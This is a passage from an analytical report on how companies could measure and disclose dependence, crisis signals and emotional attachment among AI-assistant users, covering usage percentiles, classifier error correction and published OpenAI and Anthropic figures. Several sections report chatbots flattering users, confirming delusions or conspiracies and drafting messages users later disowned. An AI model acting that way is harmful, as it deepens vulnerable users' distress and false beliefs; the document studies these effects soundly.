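For general assistants, the amount of use looks less informative. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 766 people who had also completed a standard depression questionnaire. The 195 with at least moderate symptoms had a median of 101 conversations, compared with 106 for the others. The group with symptoms held a larger share of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% against 9.7%), and a larger share concerned loneliness (2.2% against 0.8%).

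Even the content of messages only weakly predicted which participants had symptoms of depression. The best model that Sehgal and colleagues trained on participants' language identified 49% of those with symptoms. Of the people it flagged, 34% had symptoms, compared with about 25% if people had been flagged at random. Depression and dependence can occur separately, but a company trying to identify troubled users from volume of use alone should expect at least as much difficulty.

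In their experiment, Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. People who spent more time with AI each day gained no more from stopping than people who spent less, but loneliness fell more among those who had held their accounts for longer. Perhaps AI had become part of their routines, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, so giving it up changed more of their day. If so, account age, which companies already have, would be a useful addition to any table of usage. However, the experiment only included people with at least 15 minutes of daily use, so it could not compare heavy users with very light ones.

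The study also gives a reason to prefer companies' records to people's memories. Two weeks after the experiment, participants who had given up AI for 14 days reported considerably less use than the comparison group. ChatGPT records shared by some participants showed no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or minutes.

Only one of these later experiments randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or do something else. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes the trial, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion daily for 21 days or played word games. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary use, but an average over 183 people could easily hide harm to two or three of them.

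Researchers can sometimes link usage records to questionnaires without a company's help. Sehgal's participants exported their own histories, and for *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Weber and Gummadi (2026) collected 825,000 interactions from 300 people who obtained their data under European data protection law. Donated histories are good for studying what people talk about but nearly useless for measuring the heaviest users, because a sample of 766 people contains on average less than one person above the 99.9th percentile. Only the operator has enough users to fill in that part of the table.

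### Heavy use as a test for dependence

Suppose a regulator treated more than three hours of use a day as a sign of pathological dependence. In this invented example, which uses figures that favour the threshold, 1% of 100,000 users are dependent. Of the dependent users, 40% use the assistant for more than three hours a day, compared with only 3% of the others.

That puts 400 dependent users above the line, along with 2,970 people who are not dependent (3% of 99,000). Of the 3,370 people above the line, about 12% are dependent. The other 88% might include the woman with the spinal injury and many programmers. The remaining 600 of the 1,000 dependent users are below the line, including the student who uses the assistant for 20 minutes a day.

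Heavy use is still evidence of dependence. In this example, a person above the line is about 19 times as likely to be dependent as a person below it (11.9% against 0.6%). A company could reasonably start with heavy users when deciding whom to offer an optional check-in, but heavy use would be a poor basis for cutting people off or announcing how many users are addicted.

Raising the line to six hours doesn't fix the test. Suppose 15% of dependent users and 0.5% of the others pass that line. Then 150 of the 645 people above it, or 23%, are dependent, but the test misses 850 of the 1,000 dependent users. The share of users above the line is also a poor guide to trends, as is the number an imperfect classifier flags. With the line at three hours, doubling the number of dependent users would raise the share only from 3.4% to 3.7%. A popular new coding tool that increased the proportion of other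 users above the line from 3% to 4% would raise the overall share from 3.4% to 4.4%.

### Adding questionnaire scores

A percentile table would still be worth publishing. Outsiders could see from it how many people use an assistant for most of their waking hours, which they cannot now work out, and whether that number was growing. If companies used the same definitions, outsiders could also compare them. A sudden rise at the 99.9th percentile after the release of a new voice would justify an investigation. But the table would not show whether the heaviest users were writing software or unable to stop.

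A company could find out by putting questions to a random sample of users in each band of use. It should report loss of control and harm separately, since total scores on the usual scales also count enthusiasm. If the answers identified dependent users correctly, the invented service would produce something like this:

| Average daily use | Users | Dependent users | Share of band |
|---|---|---|---|
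| Under 1 hour | 88,000 | 250 | 0.3% |
| 1 to 3 hours | 8,630 | 350 | 4.1% |
| Over 3 hours | 3,370 | 400 | 11.9% |

A reader could now see that most dependent users are below three hours a day, and a quarter are below one. A second company might have the same number of users in each band but only 40 dependent users in the top band, perhaps because it sells mainly to programmers. The two services would look identical if they published only percentiles. The new column would also let readers judge the coding tool's effect correctly, since the share of dependent users in the top band would fall while their number stayed at 400.

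The sample has to include a larger share of heavy users than the user base does. A simple random sample of 1,000 people would include about 34 who pass three hours, and only four of those would be dependent, too few to track a trend. Surveying 1,000 people in each usage band and weighting the answers by the band's true size would solve this. Refusals are a harder problem. OpenAI's 2024 survey was optional and appeared only on the ChatGPT website, although Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. People ashamed of their use may close the survey, so a company should publish the response rate for every band.

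OpenAI linked those survey replies to account identifiers, and it had both completed surveys and mostly English conversations for about 400 heavy users, so the technical means to report scores by band exist. Those scores would not show why the top band scores worse. Long use may harm people, or people in difficulty may stay longer. The cause matters a great deal to a company considering a daily limit, which would help only if long use is harmful, but less to one deciding where to offer help.

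## How a person's use changes over time

A table of usage bands covers a single month, even with survey answers beside it. It does not show whether the people in trouble in March are still in trouble in September, or have recovered while others took their place. A company needs to find help for a few users in lasting trouble, but if new cases keep appearing, it should look for what in its product is causing them.

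### The same people or new ones

A weekly rate of dependence doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. Suppose a company with a million users reports every week that 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, show signs of dependence. If they are the same 1,500 people all year, the yearly figure is also 0.15%. If each person shows signs for only one week and new people replace them every week, the yearly total is 52 × 1,500, or 78,000 people, which is 7.8% of a stable user base.

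Prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by the average duration of a case. *Type 1 diabetes in 2017* uses this rule to estimate how many people have the disease, and notes that it assumes a steady state, in which as many cases end as begin. The rule is approximate because people who already have a condition cannot become new cases. *Measures and models for causal inference in cross-sectional studies* gives the exact prevalence as I × D ÷ (1 + I × D), where I is the rate of new cases among people without the condition and D is the average duration. The correction is tiny at a prevalence of 0.15%, but it matters for common conditions. When I × D equals 1, the approximate rule gives a prevalence of 100%, while the exact figure is 50%.

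The table applies the rule to the million users, assuming that nobody has two episodes.

| Average length of an episode | New cases a week | Users with an episode during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1,500 | 7.8% |
| 4 weeks | 375 | 2.1% |
| 4 months | 88 | 0.6% |
| All year (the same people) | 0 | 0.15% |

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) provides limited evidence on how long such episodes last. It analyzes 185 reports of harm that the Human Line Project, a support group, had collected from users and their families. In the 84 reports that gave a length, symptoms had lasted a median of four months, and the middle half ranged from six weeks to nine months. This weakly supports the third row. The rule uses the mean, which a few very long cases would raise, and 30 people still had symptoms when the reports came in. But short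 episodes are probably underrepresented, because people whose symptoms pass within a week are less likely to contact a support group.

Gaming research offers longer records. *Gambling-like gaming, offline leisure, and help-seeking in problematic gaming among Flemish adolescents* describes three yearly surveys. In each, 1.5% to 1.9% of young gamers met the cut-off for problematic gaming. Among those who took part every time, 4.1% met it at least once but nobody met it in all three years, so the group meeting it changed over time. In *Natural course of behavioral addictions*, 51 of the 72 men who reported excessive online chatting (with people, not programs) over five years did so in only one year.

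*A Cross-Lagged Study of Developmental Trajectories of Video Game Engagement* lists other studies' estimates of the share of disordered gamers who remain disordered after two years, which range from 84% to less than 1%. Some of this change is probably an artefact of cut-offs, since a person just above one can drop below it by changing a single answer. In *A prospective study of the motivational and health dynamics* of gaming disorder, the individual criteria were moderately stable over six months, but no participant who met the diagnostic threshold at the start still met it at the end.

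### Following accounts over time

A company has to follow individual accounts over time to find out which row of the table describes it. One useful statistic is persistence, the share of users averaging more than three hours a day this month who still do so six months later. A fixed threshold works better than "the top 1%" because newcomers can push someone out of the top 1% even if that person hasn't cut down. The company should also divide the users who fall below the threshold into those who use the assistant less and those who have stopped using it.

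Persistence measures how long a pattern of use lasts, which doesn't show whether the use is harmful. The woman with the spinal injury would stay above three hours for years. One person interviewed for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) used a therapeutic chat daily for six months and then stopped, comparing it to a successful therapy. Stopping can also be a bad sign, though a usage log would show only a drop to zero. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarizes the case of an isolated user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot over more than a year, then quit entirely, in something like grief, when an update made it colder.

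A second statistic is the share of users whose use doubles and stays high. A workable definition would count people who at least double their three-month average and hold the new level for another three months. It needs a minimum, such as 30 minutes a day, to exclude people who went from two minutes to four. Even then, most growth may be harmless. People tend to use ChatGPT more as they get used to it, and a new job can double a person's use. In the experiment *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every condition felt closer to the chatbot over successive sessions and found it more competent and useful.

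The definition could miss slow growth in use. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) mostly came to chatbots for work or study and drifted into asking about their relationships and feelings, so gradually that many did not notice. Comparing each person's use with their use in the same month a year earlier would catch more of these gradual changes.

The third statistic is the share of users whom a classifier flags in several separate weeks. Suppose the classifier from the earlier example, which catches 80% of dependent users and wrongly flags 2% of the others, runs afresh each week for 12 weeks. If its mistakes are independent, only about 15 of the 9,900 unaffected users will get three or more flags, while nearly all 100 dependent users will. Precision rises from 29% to about 87%. Real mistakes are not independent, however, because a novelist with a suicidal narrator could trigger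 a flag every week until the book is finished. The statistic also misses short crises, so it should be reported alongside the weekly figure.

Some companies may have to build ways to measure usage before they can disclose it. Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, told Engadget that the company had no internal system for measuring time spent on Claude when it began work on Reflect, a dashboard that shows people their own habits (*How to use Claude's Reflect dashboard*).

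### Changes in what people talk about

A person's reasons for using AI can change while their hours of use stay the same. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 adults a year after they took part in a five-week experiment. Those who had said in 2024 that they used AI at all for company or escape scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use in 2025 than those who had not. Problematic use also correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44).

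The gap between those two correlations is weaker evidence than it looks. Suh and colleagues measured purpose, frequency and problems in the same survey, and the problem scale includes turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety. Scores on that scale were also low, with only seven people above the midpoint. But the 2024 answers did come first, an advantage most studies in this field lack.

OpenAI has directly tracked changes in the emotional content of conversations. In its 2024 study of heavy ChatGPT users, selected by their usage on their busiest day, Phang and colleagues calculated the daily share of each user's conversations in which a classifier detected a given affective cue. They then fitted a straight line to those shares for each user and classifier. A rising line meant that the cue appeared in a growing share of that person's conversations. They included only users active on at least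 14 days, roughly the most active half of the group.

Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group rose. Phang and colleagues had too little information about events in people's lives to say whether those events or the model's behaviour caused the rises.

This is mildly reassuring, but a straight line through daily shares can miss important changes. If someone goes from two emotional conversations out of four to ten out of 40, their line falls even though they are having five times as many emotional conversations. Two terrible weeks in the middle of three months barely change the slope. People also entered the study on an exceptionally busy day, so some would probably have calmed down whatever ChatGPT did. The error can also go the other way, because with only 14 points some lines will rise by chance.

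According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), the updated report on the trial that accompanied this study found no significant effects of the assigned voices and topics on well-being, so the differences between them in the original report now look less secure.

### Signs of lost control

Loss of control is half of the test for pathological dependence, and it may show up in usage logs. Gambling companies already look for customers who chase losses or keep changing their limits. An AI assistant's logs could contain at least four similar signs.

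One possible sign of pathological reliance is that a user overrides a limit they set themselves. Claude lets people set quiet hours, and anyone who opens it during them sees a reminder and can press "Continue". Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* states that this is not a hard lock. Anthropic could report the share of people with quiet hours who continued past them on at least ten nights in a month. This would include some people who have no trouble controlling their use, such as a nurse whose shifts had changed since she chose her hours. Anthropic would also need to count removals, because someone who gave up and deleted their quiet hours would not appear in the figure.

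Dismissed break reminders are weaker evidence, especially if the user never asked for them. OpenAI introduced reminders for long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, and Windows Report's *ChatGPT Will Now Ask You to Take Breaks in Long Conversations* says users must dismiss the notice to continue. Many will do so without thinking. Claude has also told people to go to bed without being asked, and Fortune (2026) quoted a user who often got this advice at about 8:30 in the morning. A more informative figure would be how long people continue after a reminder they set themselves.

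To detect use through the night, a company could count the days on which a user's longest break from the assistant was under five hours. This is better than counting messages after midnight, because a night worker who sleeps from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. still has a six-hour break. The measure could wrongly flag the parent of a newborn or two people who share an account, and it would also miss many people with pathological reliance. Only 15.7% of the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied mentioned lost sleep, and 13% mentioned compulsive use, although some people may have left these out.

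The last sign is that a person deletes their account or chats and later returns. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) analyzed 318 posts about Character.AI, and 15 described quitting and then coming back, often to the same level of use or a higher one. A user in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) had repeatedly deleted their account and chats to quit ChatGPT. But people also delete chats for privacy, or close an account to save money and reopen it when they need it. A company can recognize a returning user only if it has kept something that identifies the deleted account.

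As with hours of use, a company could test how well each sign indicates pathological reliance by asking users with and without the sign whether they have tried and failed to cut down.

### Logs from people who came to harm

Donated chat logs show in far more detail how use goes wrong, but they cover very few people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose families had reported it. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and some people had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Many went through repeated crises, and one died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

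The median conversation was 14 messages long, but the average works out to about 82, so a few very long conversations must contain much of the text. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long as it otherwise would have. Moore and colleagues caution that such messages could either prolong use or result from it.

Moore and colleagues also warn against using their labels to classify other people's conversations. Every log in their sample showed signs of delusion because they had excluded those that did not, and they had no comparison group. Users in the sample averaged about twenty thousand messages, which would be alarming only if unharmed users rarely reached that number. Only the operators can check that. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized records of harm with researchers, including borderline cases in which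 nobody reported harm.

Logs can help show how much the model contributes, which the slope analysis left open. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies was the strongest force sustaining delusional content, stronger than either its influence on the user or the user's influence on it. *DelusionEval* (2026) had current chatbots continue conversation histories from 18 harmed users, and the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of delusional spirals. Because the users' words were fixed, changes in their lives could not explain the replies, but the method cannot show how those replies would have affected a person.

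In the 86 reports to the Human Line Project that gave a date of onset, harm mostly began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI gave ChatGPT memory across chats and acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Morrin and colleagues note that the cluster may only reflect growing use. The project started collecting reports in August 2025, so later cases had less time to come in. The number of new cases per 100,000 users each month would account for growth in use and show whether the update coincided with a real rise in harm.

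### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until August 7, 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. After protests, OpenAI brought it back, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13, "with only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT‑4o each day" (OpenAI, 2026).

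That figure has the same ambiguity as the weekly 0.15%. The Decoder took it to mean 0.1% of users on any given day, who might be different people each time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in Fortune, took it to mean that 0.1% used the model every day. The first reading could include a much larger number of occasional users, while the second describes a small, devoted group.

The denominator of the 0.1% figure is also a problem, because only paid subscribers could select a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If one user in 20 paid (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so even 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people.

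Some users were distraught when GPT-4o was removed. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the first removal, quotes people who described losing a friend, including one who believed their companion "Rui" existed only on GPT-4o. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts. Posting peaked around the February retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 36.7% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 30.6% its style and quality, 29.3% users' rights, and 28.2% the lack of an equivalent. A post could count under two reasons.

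Grief at losing a model does not make the earlier reliance on it pathological, and these people posted about it ten times each on average, so they are not typical even of its admirers. OpenAI could provide better evidence from its own records. It could take the subscribers who chose GPT-4o on at least 20 days in January and report how many moved to another model, how many left, and how many began to have conversations that suggested a crisis, with users of other models for comparison. Everyone lost the model on the same day, so private misfortunes such as bereavements and job losses, which fall on different days, could not explain a sudden change across the whole group.

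## Conversations that signal crisis or attachment

OpenAI would have to identify crisis-signal conversations to find out whether losing GPT-4o pushed people into crisis. These are conversations that a classifier or human reader has labelled as showing possible suicidal intent, psychosis, mania or a similar emergency. OpenAI already looks for them, and in October 2025 it estimated how many ChatGPT users have such conversations and how many seem strongly attached to ChatGPT.

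### OpenAI's estimates

The figures below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Weekly users are all the people active in a given week.

| What the conversations or messages indicate | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible mental health emergency related to psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (abnormally high mood and energy) | 0.07% | 0.01% |
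| Potential suicidal planning or intent, explicit signs only | 0.15% | Not given |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent, explicit or implicit signs | Not given | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Based on ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users at the time, Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* estimated that 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal intent and 1.2 million had a potentially unhealthy bond with the chatbot. These groups may overlap, since one person can show signs of both self-harm and emotional reliance. Together they make up between 0.15% of users, if they overlap as much as possible, and 0.37%, if they don't overlap at all.

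The two suicide figures use different definitions, so their ratio would be meaningless. Dividing the attachment figures is reasonable, assuming that OpenAI used the same definition for users and messages. If 0.15% of users send the 0.03% of messages that show attachment, each of them sends, on average, a fifth as many attachment messages as the average user sends messages in total. If the average user sent 25 messages a week (an invented figure), that would be five attachment messages a week.

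OpenAI's guide to emotional reliance distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning use, such as potential signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. This description is close to the harm half of the test for pathological dependence but leaves out loss of control. The published figure has a looser label, "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", which might include the widower who talks about his wife every night. It would probably exclude the student who cannot choose a course without asking the assistant, because she expresses no affection for it.

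OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change. It also reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when rating whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. They were not rating whether users were ill or dependent, so this figure does not show how often two psychiatrists would agree that a user was showing signs of mania.

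OpenAI's later updates have not included new estimates. Its February 2026 update describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Its May update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reports that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a November study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, still relied on the 0.15% figure for suicidal planning or intent.

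### How errors distort a rare rate

Suppose that 0.15% of users have conversations showing suicidal planning or intent, and that OpenAI's classifier has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 1,350 of the 1,500 real cases and wrongly flag about 1,000 other users. The flagged share would be about 0.235%, and only 57% of the flagged users would be real cases.

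Anyone who knows the recall and specificity can undo this distortion. The flagged rate is the sum of the real cases caught and the false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.00235 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), which comes back to 0.15%.

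OpenAI's 0.15% may be a flagged rate, uncorrected for detection errors. If so, the true rate depends heavily on error rates that OpenAI has not published, and the table uses invented ones.

| Recall | Specificity | True rate if 0.15% are flagged | Number among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.99% | 0.28% | 2.2 million |
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.16% | 1.2 million |
| 90% | 99.95% | 0.11% | 890,000 |
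| 90% | 99.9% | 0.06% | 440,000 |

The highest number is about five times the lowest. Specificity cannot be below 99.85% here, because false alarms alone would then exceed 0.15% of users.

OpenAI has published the estimated rates, outlines of its definitions and its approximate number of users. It has not published recall, specificity, precision or a margin of error, or explained whether it corrected the estimates for classification errors. It acknowledges in a footnote that catching a useful share of real cases means accepting some false positives.

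Measuring specificity to a hundredth of a percentage point would take an enormous number of hand-checked cases. A company could use precision instead, since the true rate also equals the flagged rate times precision, divided by recall. Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because clinicians only need to read a few hundred flagged conversations. Recall is much harder to estimate, because missed cases are rare among unflagged users. In the example, the classifier misses 150 people per million, so a clinician who read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users would expect to find one or two of the missed people. It would be more efficient to read mainly the conversations that the classifier came close to flagging, and to weight the results to correct for this selection.

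Even a published accuracy figure may not be usable. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) summarizes research by McBain and colleagues, who ran a classifier on 620,699 conversations from the public WildChat collection. They counted 0.21% of conversations as being about mental health when they required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% when they accepted any mental health content, whoever it concerned.

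On 370 hand-labelled conversations, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 95% and a precision of 67%. A specificity of 95% means it wrongly flags about 5% of unrelated conversations. That is more than either published share, so the correction formula gives a true rate below zero. The probable reason is that the labelled set was unusual. The three accuracy figures are consistent only if about a tenth of its conversations were real cases, and a set with that many may also contain more borderline conversations. The set was also too small to measure a specificity near 99.9%, which means one false flag per thousand unrelated conversations.

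Applying different definitions to the same conversations with the same classifier produced shares that differed by a factor of 23, a larger difference than errors are likely to make. McBain and colleagues suggest reporting crisis conversations, requests for clinical help and broader emotional use as separate tiers. OpenAI's figure of 0.01% of messages for psychosis or mania and a survey's finding that 72% of teenagers had used AI chatbots as companions can both be right, and separate tiers would stop readers from comparing them.

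### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's figures mostly describe conversations rather than users. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started from about 4.5 million conversations and classed 2.9% as affective, meaning people came for emotional or psychological reasons, such as coaching, counselling, companionship or relationship advice. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. Anthropic left out extreme usage and the reinforcement of delusions, and did not analyze individual users. It therefore described the low share as a finding about typical use and left dependence for later research.

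Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) came closer to counting people. Anthropic filtered 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 for unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of these, the user asked what to do in their own life. The filter stops a few very active users from dominating the figure, but 6% is still not the share of people who ask Claude for guidance, because someone who asked for it every Sunday and wrote code all week would probably be represented by a conversation about code.

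*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of the published studies to measuring dependence. The study used Claude to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. It also rated four conditions that might increase this risk, including attachment to the assistant and reliance on it. Reliance is moderate if the user has difficulty functioning without AI and is distressed when it is unavailable, and severe if the user cannot function without it, as in "I can't get through my day without you".

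Anthropic reported severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500 conversations and severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200. Severe vulnerability, which includes acute crises and imminent danger, appeared in about 1 in 300. Severe disempowerment potential most often took the form of reality distortion, such as confirming a user's delusions, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

None of these rates is directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.15% of users. Suppose everyone has ten conversations a week. A rate of 1 in 2,500 conversations then means 1 in 250 users if each severely reliant person reveals the reliance in only one conversation, or 1 in 2,500 users if they reveal it in all ten. Anthropic's overall rate could also fall without anyone being helped, if coding made up a larger share of conversations. Software development accounts for about 40% of Claude conversations and hardly ever shows disempowerment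 potential, while about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle show it at a moderate or severe level.

Sharma and colleagues compared the classifier's ratings with human labels on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate, severe), and more than 95% were within one level. That agreement is good for most purposes, but it only weakly supports the rates of severe reliance. Moderate reliance was about five times as common as severe reliance, so if the classifier had rated a fifth of the moderate cases one level too high, the count of severe cases would roughly double. An earlier screening step also discarded about a tenth of the conversations that had any moderate or severe rating.

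Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the risk had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they appeared to have acted against their values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted, and some wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, because a person who regrets taking Claude's advice may not return to say so.

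Anthropic also runs a classifier for suicide and self-harm, which triggers a banner pointing to helplines. According to Anthropic, it flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts. That is sensible for a banner, because seeing one barely inconveniences a novelist, but a count of banners would be a poor estimate of how many people are at risk. Anthropic has published how often its models respond appropriately in tests, but not how often the classifier flags a conversation.

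The wording of the labelling instructions can also inflate a rate. In the appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic advises researchers who use its analysis tool not to draw conclusions about harm from questions that make Claude name a problem in every conversation. Claude will find one, however small, unless it can answer that there is nothing notable. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledges.

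### Comparing the rate with a baseline

OpenAI's rate of 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent is alarming if it is higher than the rate among similar people who don't use ChatGPT, and perhaps reassuring if it is lower. The much higher rate in national surveys doesn't show that ChatGPT users are unusually safe. Platformer quotes the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American charity, as reporting that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, which is 84 times OpenAI's figure.

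The survey covers a year, while OpenAI's estimate covers a week. As with dependence, converting one into the other requires knowing how long episodes last. The survey's 12.6% could correspond to an average weekly rate anywhere from about 0.24%, if each person had such thoughts in only one week, to 12.6%, if they all had them every week.

The survey also covered serious suicidal thoughts among young Americans, while OpenAI looked for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent among users of all ages worldwide. A young American with serious suicidal thoughts who asks ChatGPT only about a spreadsheet would count in the survey but not in OpenAI's estimate.

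A better baseline would come from asking a random sample of ChatGPT users, and non-users of similar age, sex and country, whether they had suicidal thoughts in the past seven days. If OpenAI linked the users' answers to their records, it could also learn what share of users with suicidal thoughts mention them to ChatGPT. Without that share, readers cannot tell whether 0.15% represents most suicidal users or a small minority.

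The useful comparisons for emotional attachment to ChatGPT are with other assistants and with earlier versions of ChatGPT. Non-users cannot provide a baseline because they have nothing to be attached to.

### Does the assistant attract, reveal or worsen distress?

If users had a higher rate than similar non-users, the assistant might be attracting people who were already distressed, or making them worse. The number of crisis conversations might also rise because people have begun to reveal distress they used to keep to themselves.

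There is good evidence that chatbots attract people in distress. A survey cited by Stanford researchers found that 49% of people who reported mental health problems had used chatbots for support, while the researchers' own survey of 2,000 American adults found that 24% had used language models for mental health purposes. The surveys were separate, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) compares groups within one survey and reports that young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to ask chatbots for advice about it. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* describes people turning to chatbots during a crisis, when there are barriers to using human services. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues,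 2026) estimates that 27% of AI users use it for this purpose, though earlier estimates ranged from 3% to 70%.

The RAND survey also supports the idea that chatbots reveal hidden distress. Of the young people who asked chatbots for mental health advice, 63% had told nobody they did so. Some may have told a friend about the problem itself, but many were probably writing things that no one else knew. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* points to a known association between feeling like a burden and having suicidal thoughts. A person who feels like a burden may find it easier to confide in a program than in a relative. A rising crisis rate could therefore be partly good news, because it could mean that more people are asking for help.

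Whether assistants worsen distress is harder to establish. Sharma and colleagues grouped about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting reality, and in most groups the problem intensified as the conversation went on. In some, Claude confirmed that the user was the target of a conspiracy, and the user returned with a more elaborate version. But Sharma and colleagues selected these conversations because they had gone badly, so we would expect to find escalation. Some of the users might have become more deluded even without an assistant.

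Evidence of improvement has a similar weakness. Anthropic's 2025 study found that people's messages typically became slightly more positive over supportive conversations. But as Anthropic points out, people tend to begin by describing a problem and then discuss it more calmly. Their language may therefore improve even if they feel no better. The study also excluded delusions, where worsening seems most likely.

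Users' approval is also a poor guide. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more thumbs-up than average. Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. In RAND's survey, 92% of those who sought mental health advice from chatbots found it at least somewhat helpful, though the researchers thought the chatbots' flattery might partly explain this.

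A company could separate the explanations better than an outsider can, starting with timing. If people show signs of crisis as often in their first week as they do a year later, attraction or disclosure is the more likely explanation. If the rate climbs with time, the assistant may be contributing, although distressed people may also keep their accounts longer. A reader of the conversations can also check whether the user or the assistant introduced the idea. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* gives this as a reason why Moore turned to real chat logs after testing chatbots with simulated messages.

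Random assignment would provide stronger evidence. If a company gave a new model to a random half of its users, both halves would contain about the same share of people who were already distressed, so distressed people's attraction to the new model could not explain a later difference in crisis rates. But a warmer model might lead more people to talk about suicidal thoughts without causing more people to have them, so the company would also need to ask a sample from each half how they had been feeling.

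### Rates by usage, age and model

OpenAI gave a single rate for all users of ChatGPT, and such a rate can fall even when the rate in every group of users rises. Suppose a quarter of users are under 25 and have a crisis rate of 0.30%, while the rest have a rate of 0.10%, which makes the overall rate 0.15%. A year later, both groups' rates have risen by a tenth, to 0.33% and 0.11%, but so many older people have joined that only 15% of users are under 25. The overall rate has fallen to 0.143%. Older people's share of messages has been growing, so this could easily happen at ChatGPT.

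Age also affects how a company should respond. RAND found that asking chatbots for mental health advice was more common at 18 to 21 than at 12 to 17, so protections that end at 18 would miss the group more likely to ask. A single overall rate of crisis conversations cannot show whether they follow the same age pattern.

Breaking the rate down by amount of use would address dependence most directly. Someone who opens ChatGPT for the first time during a crisis is not dependent on it. The same message is more worrying from someone who has used it six hours a day for months, but both count equally in the single rate. If signs of crisis or attachment were concentrated among the heaviest users, a company would have reason to examine what those users were doing and how the assistant was replying. If the signs were spread evenly across levels of use, limiting hours would probably do little.

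People who write more have more chances to trigger a false alarm. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000. It will flag about 0.02% of unaffected users who send 20 messages a week, and about 2% of those who send 2,000. The heavy users would appear to be in crisis a hundred times as often even if none of them were. A company should correct the rate for false alarms separately in each band of use. It should also sort people by how much they used the assistant in the month before, since a crisis can make someone write more.

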